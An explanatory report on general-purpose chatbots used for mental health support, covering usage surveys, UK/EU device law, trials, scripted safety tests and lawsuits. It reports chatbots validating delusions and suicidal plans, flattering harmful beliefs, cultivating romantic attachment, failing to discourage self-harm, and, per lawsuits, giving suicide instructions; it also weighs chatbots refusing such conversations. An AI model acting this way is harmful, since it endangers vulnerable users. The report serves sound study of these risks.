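# General-purpose chatbots used for mental health: medical device law and who should audit them

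## How people use general chatbots for mental health, and what device regulation does

General assistants are chatbots that companies sell for any task, not specifically for health. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to write letters and fix code, and many also tell them about a panic attack, weeks of low mood or thoughts of suicide. The reply comes at once, at any hour, and can look much like a counsellor's, with a question about what happened, a possible cause, a breathing exercise and a helpline number.

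No health regulator has assessed general-purpose chatbots for mental health use. The US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has authorised no chatbot of any kind for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from GAO, the office that audits US federal programmes for Congress. The companies behind the large general assistants have not registered them as medical devices in the UK or the EU. Researchers writing in *Nature* called the health use of such chatbots "a major gap in health policy", according to Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026).

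It is harder to say whether the gap lies in the law or in its enforcement. Device law covers products whose makers intend them to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease, and the makers of general assistants say they do not intend their products for these uses.

### How many people do this

In a Censuswide poll, 37% of UK adults said they had used an AI chatbot, regularly or occasionally, to support their mental health or wellbeing. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports the poll, which surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for the charity between 27 October and 3 November 2025. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK device regulator, cites the figure in its press release *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), but credits it only to "recent research". The share was 64% among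 people aged 25 to 34 and 15% among those 55 and over. Of the users, 66% had gone to general assistants and 29% to specialist products, so roughly a quarter of UK adults had used a general assistant in this way.

The words "or wellbeing" probably raise that figure, since they cover people who asked for tips on sleeping better. Gifford (2026), in *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?*, reports a YouGov poll with narrower wording, in which 59% of UK adults said they would never use a chatbot to talk about their mental health. Another survey of 2,000 UK adults, by the government's AI Security Institute, found that one in three had used AI for "emotional support or social interaction" and one in 25 did so daily. AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support* notes that this count includes voice assistants such as Alexa.

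GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. This matches the survey in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) by RAND, a research organisation. The survey asked 1,009 people of that age in November 2025 whether they had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. It found that 19.2% had, which RAND scales up to about 8.2 million young people, compared with 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had seen a counsellor. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody. The question was broad enough to include a teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam. The survey also did not separate therapy chatbots from general ones, as Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026) points out.

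In a study reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

People use chatbots partly because care is scarce. Only about half of people in England with common mental health problems receive treatment, and most of those treated get medication, not therapy, according to Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026). When the charity Mind surveyed people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the previous year, 60% said they had done so instead of using formal support such as NHS talking therapies. *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, from BACP, the UK association for counsellors and psychotherapists, reports that 20% of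 people aged 16 to 24 have used AI instead of speaking to a therapist. But some young people use chatbots as well as seeing a clinician. Using the RAND data, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had nearly twice the odds of also asking a chatbot.

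The companies' own counts are far larger and much less specific. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) raised the figure to more than 300 million. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) counted prompts about "healthcare" instead and reported one in four of some 800 million users, or about 200 million. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports over 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, which include Bing search as well as the Copilot assistant. Very little of this traffic may concern mental health. The same team analysed half a million Copilot health conversations from January 2026 and found that emotions and wellbeing made up 3.4% of health queries by day and 5.2% at night.

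OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025, also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted these rates to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on that month's 800 million weekly users. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 rates still hold, they would now give 1.5 million and 700,000 people.

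These estimates are uncertain. OpenAI warns that they may change materially, that the groups overlap, and that its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Because these events are so rare, even a low error rate can distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, those mistakes alone would come to about 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. The system will also miss people who are in danger but don't say so. The estimates also don't show whether chatbots cause these crises, since among hundreds of millions of people, some would be in crisis on any given day without one. Transluce, a group that tests AI models, found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut ones.

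These figures are not directly comparable. The surveys count people who remember having done something, while the companies count users in a week or questions in a day and use software to decide which conversations qualify. A question about knee pain counts toward OpenAI's 300 million but not toward any of the survey figures. Gawel's third is a share of AI users, not of all adults. The 37% and 0.15% figures do not contradict each other, since asking for help with stress is common and disclosing a suicide plan is rare. The surveys do support the claim that using chatbots for mental health is common, and RAND's two surveys support the claim that it is growing among young people. None of these figures measures how often an assistant offers something like a diagnosis or a course of treatment, which is what a device regulator would most like to know.

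### Four kinds of product

The word "chatbot" covers products that the law may treat differently. BACP, responding to an MHRA consultation in February 2026, asked the regulator to separate AI tools for clinical care from those the public uses outside formal healthcare.

General assistants such as ChatGPT fall on the public side of that line, as do companion apps such as Character.AI, which offer a character to talk to and form an attachment with. Wellness apps, such as the meditation and bedtime-story app Calm, are mostly outside device regulation because they aim at general wellbeing and make no claim about a disease. Purpose-built therapy software, such as the chatbot Wysa, delivers techniques from psychological treatment. Mental Health UK lists Wysa among the specialist products.

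There is no sharp line between the last two. GAO describes developers who say their chatbots use therapeutic approaches to improve the user's *wellness*, which lets them draw on therapy's credibility without claiming to treat anything. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation for their chatbots, which speeds up review but is not authorisation.

Companies have also added health features to their general assistants. OpenAI first tried a separate health space inside ChatGPT, but found that over 70% of the health conversations of people with access took place outside it. Since July 2026, American users have been able to let ChatGPT draw on their connected medical records in any conversation. Microsoft's Copilot Health keeps its conversations separate from ordinary Copilot chats, as Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026) reported. The difference could matter to a regulator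 who wanted to treat only the health part of an assistant as a device, because that part is separate in Copilot but no longer in ChatGPT.

### What device regulation does

A company with an app for panic attacks must first state what the app is for. This statement is called the *intended purpose* ("intended use" in US law). An app described as treating panic disorder in adults has a medical purpose and is a medical device, while one described as helping people feel calmer is probably a wellness product that can be sold straight away. The company that states the intended purpose becomes the manufacturer and is legally responsible for the device, even if another firm supplied the underlying foundation model.

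The next step is to determine the device's risk class, which depends on how much harm it could do if it went wrong. The MHRA's *Digital mental health technologies guidance launched to help manufacturers and safeguard users*, from February 2025, sets out the British scheme. Manufacturers certify their own compliance for devices in Class I, the lowest, but an outside body must assess devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III. This is an approved body in the UK and a notified body in the EU, both designated by the authorities to check devices against the law. In the US, the FDA reviews devices itself.

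The assessors ask for evidence of how the manufacturer built and tested the software, which hazards it foresaw and what it did about them, and whether the app helps people with panic disorder as claimed. If they are satisfied, the manufacturer registers the device and may sell it for the stated purpose. A substantial change to the product can require another assessment.

After a device goes on sale, post-market surveillance rules still require the manufacturer to monitor how it performs and report serious harm. If a user attempted suicide after the app had missed clear warning signs, the manufacturer would have to investigate and tell the regulator, which can demand a correction or take the product off the market.

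None of this puts the app into the NHS. That depends largely on the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments and technologies work well enough, at a reasonable cost, for the health service to use them. On 23 November 2026, NICE and the MHRA launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock, a sandbox in which companies and regulators work out together how to evaluate such products. It builds on the recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported that September. Companies apply to join, so the sandbox reaches firms that want to work with regulators.

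A company that states no medical purpose never enters this sequence, unless a regulator decides that its product has one anyway. Other public bodies may still have authority over it. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive and unfair business practices in the US. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of foundation models under the EU AI Act. Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models, mainly for security risks. None of these bodies exists mainly to check whether a product is good for a person with depression.

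### What "unregistered medical device" asserts

Some critics call general assistants unregistered medical devices. The assistants are unregistered, but that is a fault only if they already count as medical devices in law. If they do, their makers have been selling devices with no risk class, no assessment and no system for reporting harm, and regulators could act now under existing statutes. People who call general assistants *unregulated* are making nearly the opposite claim, that existing statutes don't cover them and legislators need to write new ones.

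The case for the accusation starts with what the products do. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports for the Pew Research Center that Americans use chatbots to diagnose themselves, among other things. If someone describes a racing heart and a fear of dying, and the chatbot names panic disorder and sets out a week of exercises, it is hard to see how it differs from the imaginary app. Critics can also argue that OpenAI's own preparations suggest a clinical purpose. The company drew on more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and it worked with more than 80 licensed experts to build MentalHealthBench, a public test of such replies.

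The makers respond that it is up to them to state their products' purpose. Microsoft says it does not intend Copilot to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and OpenAI describes its health features as "supporting, not replacing" professional care. People also diagnose themselves using textbooks and search engines, which nobody registers as medical devices. The companies' clinical work can also be explained without a medical purpose. A company that knows suicidal people are writing to its product would be reckless not to prepare for them, and a rule that treated this preparation as proof of a medical purpose would reward firms for not preparing. This last point seems right. The disclaimers are less persuasive once a company invites people to connect their medical records, though helping someone understand a lab result is still quite different from treating their depression.

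How much weight a disclaimer carries against a product's behaviour and marketing depends on the legal test, which differs between the UK, the EU and the US. The MHRA has so far kept to general terms. In November 2026 it wrote that device law might cover some of the chatbots people use for their mental health, because of their purpose, but not others. It did not say which.

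## What trials, tests and case reports show about benefit and harm

There is little evidence on how much general assistants help people with mental health problems or how often they harm them. The best-known trial of benefit tested a product that is not a general assistant, and most of the evidence on harm comes from conversations that researchers wrote or simulated.

### Trials of benefit

Researchers at Dartmouth, a US university, began developing the therapy chatbot Therabot in 2019. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through online advertisements. The trial randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using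 it without prompts for another four. Those who used it spent about six hours with it on average.

The Therabot results came out in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list. The percentages are less informative than that comparison, because they include any improvement that would have come with time anyway. A waiting list is also an easy control to beat, since people on it get no attention and have little reason to expect to feel better. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to compare Therabot with a more active control.

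Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as those giving medical advice. Together, that is about one intervention for every four people with access to the app. Heinz, a psychiatrist, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

The trial tested Therabot together with the people supervising it. Therabot's developers trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and went ahead with the trial only after more than 90% of an earlier version's replies had matched good therapeutic practice. A general assistant such as ChatGPT learned from text of every kind, its maker can change the underlying model at any time, and no clinician supervises its conversations. It might do better or worse than Therabot, but a regulator can't tell which from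 Therabot's results.

Purpose-built products do not reliably work either. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa among NHS patients waiting for talking therapy. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 of them dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found a modest benefit for depression, with the groups ending up 0.4 standard deviations apart (*d* = −0.40). Eight studies of anxiety showed no effect.

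One small trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), included a general assistant. The researchers asked 60 people to talk to ChatGPT three times a week for three weeks, as though it were a therapy chatbot. Another 44 used a therapy app called ChatMind, and 43 used neither. The trial ran between November 2024 and February 2025, when ChatGPT used the GPT-4o model. On a standard depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved more than the untreated group (*d* = −0.44), and about as much as the ChatMind group (*d* = −0.47). ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference on a second depression scale or on measures of anxiety and wellbeing.

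That one positive result is fragile. Kuta and colleagues treated the ChatGPT comparison as exploratory and did not correct it for testing four outcomes at once. A standard correction would have raised the *P* value from .02 to above the usual cut-off of .05. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, a group that includes many of the people a regulator would worry about most. The trial is some evidence that GPT-4o gave people with milder problems a short-term benefit, but very little evidence that it was safe. Although nobody reported an adverse event, a harm that affects one user in a thousand would have had only about a 6% chance of appearing among 60 people.

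Such an improvement may also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot that tried to build a relationship with them and others talked to one that avoided doing so. The first group felt slightly better (about 2.5 percentage points) immediately after a conversation, but the gain shrank with repetition and their psychosocial health did not benefit.

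### Scripted tests of harm

Researchers test how chatbots respond to suicidal users by writing or simulating the user's side of a conversation and scoring the replies, because it would be unethical to assign suicidal people to an unsupervised chatbot.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) report putting 30 single questions about suicide to five models in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times, through two routes, the public website and the application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build a model into their own products. The models were GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question directly. On the most dangerous questions,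 the websites gave direct answers 4.6% of the time and the APIs 24.8%. On the next most dangerous, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

Direct answers are not always harmful. The researchers counted a reply as direct if it gave the most common method of suicide in the US and then a crisis line number, and for someone who asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, a direct answer is better than a refusal. The difference between the API and the website is the more useful finding, because a regulator who tested only the API would not be testing what the public uses. A small company that builds a wellness app on the same API may also be selling a product without the protections of the chatbot's own website.

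*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations. The team, mostly from Singapore's media regulator, had an AI model play six suicidal characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each character talked to a chatbot for 20 turns, with passive thoughts of suicide in some runs and an explicit plan in others. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or giving instructions. The team ran 960 of these conversations on the chatbot versions in public use between May and July 2026. The table gives the share of each product's conversations that received five or more flags for harmful behaviour.

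| Product | Five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok is a general assistant, yet it did about as badly as the companion apps, so product type is a poor guide to safety. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. When the character moved from thoughts to a plan, the share of Grok's conversations with five or more flags rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%.

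Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were flagged for at least one of the nine behaviours in nearly half of their conversations. How bad that is depends on the behaviour. One is substituting for professional care, and only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with that one. The experts did not review the scoring by GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. A different judge would probably have produced different percentages, but the gap between 10% and 92.5% is too wide for the choice of judge to explain.

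In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They replayed 589 stretches of these transcripts to other models, collected a new reply to each user message, and had GPT-5.1 check the replies for 16 behaviours common in delusional spirals. Delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's false belief, had a rate of 86.2% in the original transcripts. On the same material, the rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for Grok 4.20.

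The comparison with the original transcripts overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked out stretches where the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate fell to 50.3%. The fair comparison is between that figure and GPT-5.4's 16%, which is still a large improvement. But newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviours, such as expressing romantic affection, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

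Chatbots did worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when Moore and colleagues put another 350 earlier messages before the exchange. A test that starts each question in a fresh chat, as Cantor and colleagues' did, may therefore make a product look safer than it is for people who talk to it for months. The percentages in *DelusionEval* are rough, though, because its judging method agreed with human coders only about 78% of the time. Findings from eighteen people who came to harm also don't show how ordinary users fare.

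*Between Help and Harm*, which tested how five models handle mental health crises, also found progress between model generations, with gpt-5-nano significantly safer than the older gpt-4o-mini. Mania seems to get less attention than suicide or psychosis, although *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes SIM-VAIL, an automated testing system that includes simulated users with mania.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot users with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, summarises two recurring findings from this research. Models respond appropriately to suicide questions at very high and very low levels of risk but depart from expert judgement in between. They can also match or beat trained clinicians at judging replies to suicidal thoughts, but they respond less safely than clinicians to delusions. The paper also points out that nobody has shown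 that any of these tests predicts what happens to high-risk users in real life. A chatbot could therefore be more or less safe for them than its score suggests.

### Evidence from general health advice

People also cite studies of general health advice in this debate. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2026), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four chatbots and had physicians grade the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The physicians judged between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of each chatbot's answers problematic, and between 5% (Claude) and about 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) unsafe. One example of an unsafe answer is advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a newborn if the parents followed it.

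The study's questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, not mental health. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 in late 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The chatbots often answered without first asking the questions a doctor would ask, and that finding probably does carry over. In mental health, a reply to "I can't sleep" should depend on whether the person is grieving, drinking heavily or becoming manic.

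Tests with scripted questions don't show how well people do when they consult a chatbot themselves. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes what it calls the largest user study of its kind, published in *Nature Medicine*. Members of the public read a medical scenario and consulted a chatbot about it. They identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, told OPB that people don't know what they are supposed to tell the model. People in a depressive episode are unlikely to be better at judging what to tell it.

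### What the reviews add

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) covers 119 papers, selected from 3,137 in a search for all published work on these harms. It lists 22 types of harm, including false information, flattery that confirms a harmful belief, emotional dependence and leaks of private data. The list comes from 32 papers that discuss possible harms without measuring them, and the reviewers call that work speculative. They say it is unclear how often these harms occur or how badly they affect users.

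The measured evidence also has gaps. Of 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to scripted prompts and only two examined patients' conversations with a chatbot. Six of the seven papers on "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot appears to feed a user's delusions, were conceptual. Diel and colleagues note that users may ignore a bad reply, but many probably don't. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

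There is more research on emotional dependence, with 36 papers, but most of it is correlational. Heavy users tend to be lonelier and more depressed, which could mean that chatbots make people unhappy or that unhappy people turn to chatbots. One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In an experiment with 981 people, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results better fit the explanation that unhappy people turn to chatbots, at least for the average user, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few. The review also deliberately excluded papers on benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

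An expert group from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology concluded in *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* that general-purpose models are "not convincingly safe" as stand-alone tools for self-diagnosis or treatment guidance. The group worried that people would mistake fluent conversation for effective treatment. It cited a test of psychiatric diagnosis in which a model detected 76% of true cases, but only 39% of its positive diagnoses were correct. A chatbot that performed this way with the public would tell many healthy people that they had a disorder.

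*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT, have undergone rigorous testing of whether they work. The paper credits the figure to a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues, as does *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which says the review appeared in *World Psychiatry* and covered 160 studies from 2020 to 2024. Hua and colleagues sorted the studies into technical tests, pilots of whether people would use the chatbot, and trials of whether symptoms improved. Among studies of chatbots based on large language models, 16% tested whether symptoms improved.

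The 16% is therefore a share of published studies, not of the products people use. It counts a chatbot once for each study of it and leaves out chatbots that nobody has studied. It also predates the publication of the Therabot trial. The share of products supported by a good trial is probably much lower, since companies can release chatbots far faster than researchers can test them.

### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

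Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's lawyers. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges defective design, negligence, failure to warn users and wrongful death.

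OpenAI disputes the claims. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Metz of Bloomberg that the company argued Adam had broken ChatGPT's terms of use. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act. After the suit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager seems to be in distress. This is not an admission, since a company might add such controls whether or not its product had caused a death.

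A second group of cases concerns delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, according to police. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. His own estate filed a separate federal suit over his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg allowed the federal case to proceed alongside her estate's state case in April 2026. He ruled on which court should hear which claims and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

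The state cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), covers suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. As far as published reports show, no court has yet decided whether a general assistant caused any of these deaths.

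The number of lawsuits keeps growing. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Like OpenAI, Google has been sued, and the suit alleges that its Gemini chatbot drove a man to suicide.

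A recent lawsuit bears directly on device law, although it does not concern mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence. If ChatGPT did design the schedule, that is much closer to treatment than offering sympathy or a breathing exercise.

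Lawsuits can reveal evidence that no test would, such as months of one person's real conversations. But a complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which passages to quote. Even a verdict against OpenAI would establish only what happened to one person, probably with a model the company had since replaced.

### How often harm happens, and compared with what

To calculate a rate of harm, a regulator would need to know how many people use general assistants for their mental health and how many of them are harmed as a result. Scripted tests can't supply the second number, because the researchers decide what the user says. The 46.7% of simulated crises in which Claude Sonnet 5 was flagged is therefore not an estimate of how often it harms suicidal users. Company data such as OpenAI's estimates can show how many users seem to be in crisis, but not what happened to them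 after they closed the app. Trials follow people afterwards, but they have been too small to measure rare harms. Even among the 981 people in the experiment on dependence, a harm that affects one user in a thousand would be expected to occur only about once.

The number of lawsuits could greatly overstate or understate the number of deaths that chatbots cause. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the US in 2023, as Cantor and colleagues note. If one in ten of them had talked to a chatbot in their last week simply because chatbots are popular, there would be 4,900 deaths a year with a recent chat log, even if chatbots had caused none of them. However, Draelos and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to search a person's chat history after a catastrophe, so a chatbot's part in a death may never be discovered.

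It is even harder to know what users would have done without the chatbot. A mediocre reply from ChatGPT may leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have rung a crisis line, but better off if they would have told nobody. RAND found that 63% of young people who asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody, which suggests that the group who benefit could be large. But RAND didn't ask what they would have done otherwise, and some may have kept quiet because the chatbot made it easy to. A rule that made general assistants refuse these conversations would help people who would otherwise ring a crisis line and hurt those who would tell nobody, and no study has measured the size of either group.

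## How a maker's stated purpose decides what counts as a medical device

Device regulators can act on evidence of harm only if the product is a medical device. Whether it is one depends on the purpose its maker intends. UK and EU law determine that purpose mainly from what the maker says about the product. Under US law, how the maker designed the product and what the maker knows about its use also count as evidence.

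### The UK test

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, cover software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on AI tools that transcribe medical consultations, reproduces the legal definition of intended purpose, which is the use that the manufacturer describes "on the labelling, the instructions for use and/or the promotional materials". The definition does not include how people actually use the product.

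The MHRA applied this test to products such as ChatGPT in March 2023, in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. It wrote that a model is "unlikely" to be a device if it serves only general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims, but "likely" to be one if the developer has adapted it for a medical purpose or claims that it can serve one. This was three months after ChatGPT's release and long before companies added health features to their assistants. The MHRA's November 2026 statement on mental health chatbots is no more specific.

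The MHRA gives much more detail about mental health products in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, which it last updated in July 2026. According to that document, a product's status as a device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and whether it does enough with data.

To have a medical purpose, a product must perform a clinical task and target a clinical condition or symptom. The MHRA's broad list of clinical tasks includes giving health information, tracking symptoms, teaching coping skills and acting as an "AI therapist". The target can be a named disorder, such as major depressive disorder. It can also be "low mood" or worrying, if the product seems meant for people with symptoms severe enough for a doctor to diagnose. An app that tracks an athlete's mental performance performs a clinical task but doesn't target a condition, so it has no medical purpose.

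The question about data excludes software that does little more than store or display information. This covers reading modules with fixed text and support forums that show posts unchanged, but not software that uses AI to process what people write. Even a sign-in form has what the MHRA calls high functionality if a generative AI chatbot asks the questions. Every general assistant therefore passes this part of the test, so whether it counts as a medical device depends on its purpose.

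The same guidance excludes wellness products only narrowly. A product for poor sleep is outside device law if its maker limits it to sleep problems below the clinical level and nothing else about it suggests otherwise. It is a device if the maker says it may also help people with insomnia disorder or depression, or claims that it prevents depression. A product that reduces stress in people with epilepsy is also a device, even if the stress is not a disorder, because the users already have a diagnosed disease.

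A disclaimer doesn't protect a maker who contradicts it. In its guidance on transcription tools, the MHRA rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations and online advertisements. In the MHRA's examples, a tool that only summarises consultations is not a device, but an identical tool becomes one if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Another tool has an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses, and the MHRA counts it as a device despite an on-screen warning that the suggestions don't replace traditional methods.

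The MHRA goes beyond the wording of the regulations by considering how people use a product. Its mental health guidance describes an app whose website promises only better wellbeing, but which GPs and other primary care staff regularly recommend to people with moderate depression. The MHRA infers a medical purpose from this. The manufacturer must either treat the app as a medical device, or remove any suggestion of a medical use and ensure that nobody uses it for one. The maker of a general assistant with a billion users could hardly ensure that nobody uses it medically.

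This example helps critics of general assistants, but it comes from guidance, which the MHRA accepts generally doesn't create enforceable duties. A court would start from the definition in the regulations, which depends only on what the manufacturer supplies. The MHRA also writes, in its guidance on transcription tools, that user misuse and unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". The most consistent reading is that actual use gives the regulator a reason to examine the maker's claims more closely, but doesn't by itself decide whether the product is a medical device.

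### The EU test

The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses nearly the same test. Article 2(1) covers software that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, and adds prediction and prognosis to the UK's list of purposes. Article 2(12) defines the intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in its clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble adds that software for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device, and neither is general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare.

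The EU's official guidance on medical software, MDCG 2019-11, also requires the software to do more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it. General assistants do more than that, so in the EU too the dispute is about purpose.

In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice gave makers a good deal of control over whether their products count as medical devices. A German company had tried to stop a competitor, BioSemi, from selling equipment that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, because the equipment was not certified as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The Court held that a product for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Equipment that a hospital could use may therefore fall outside device law.

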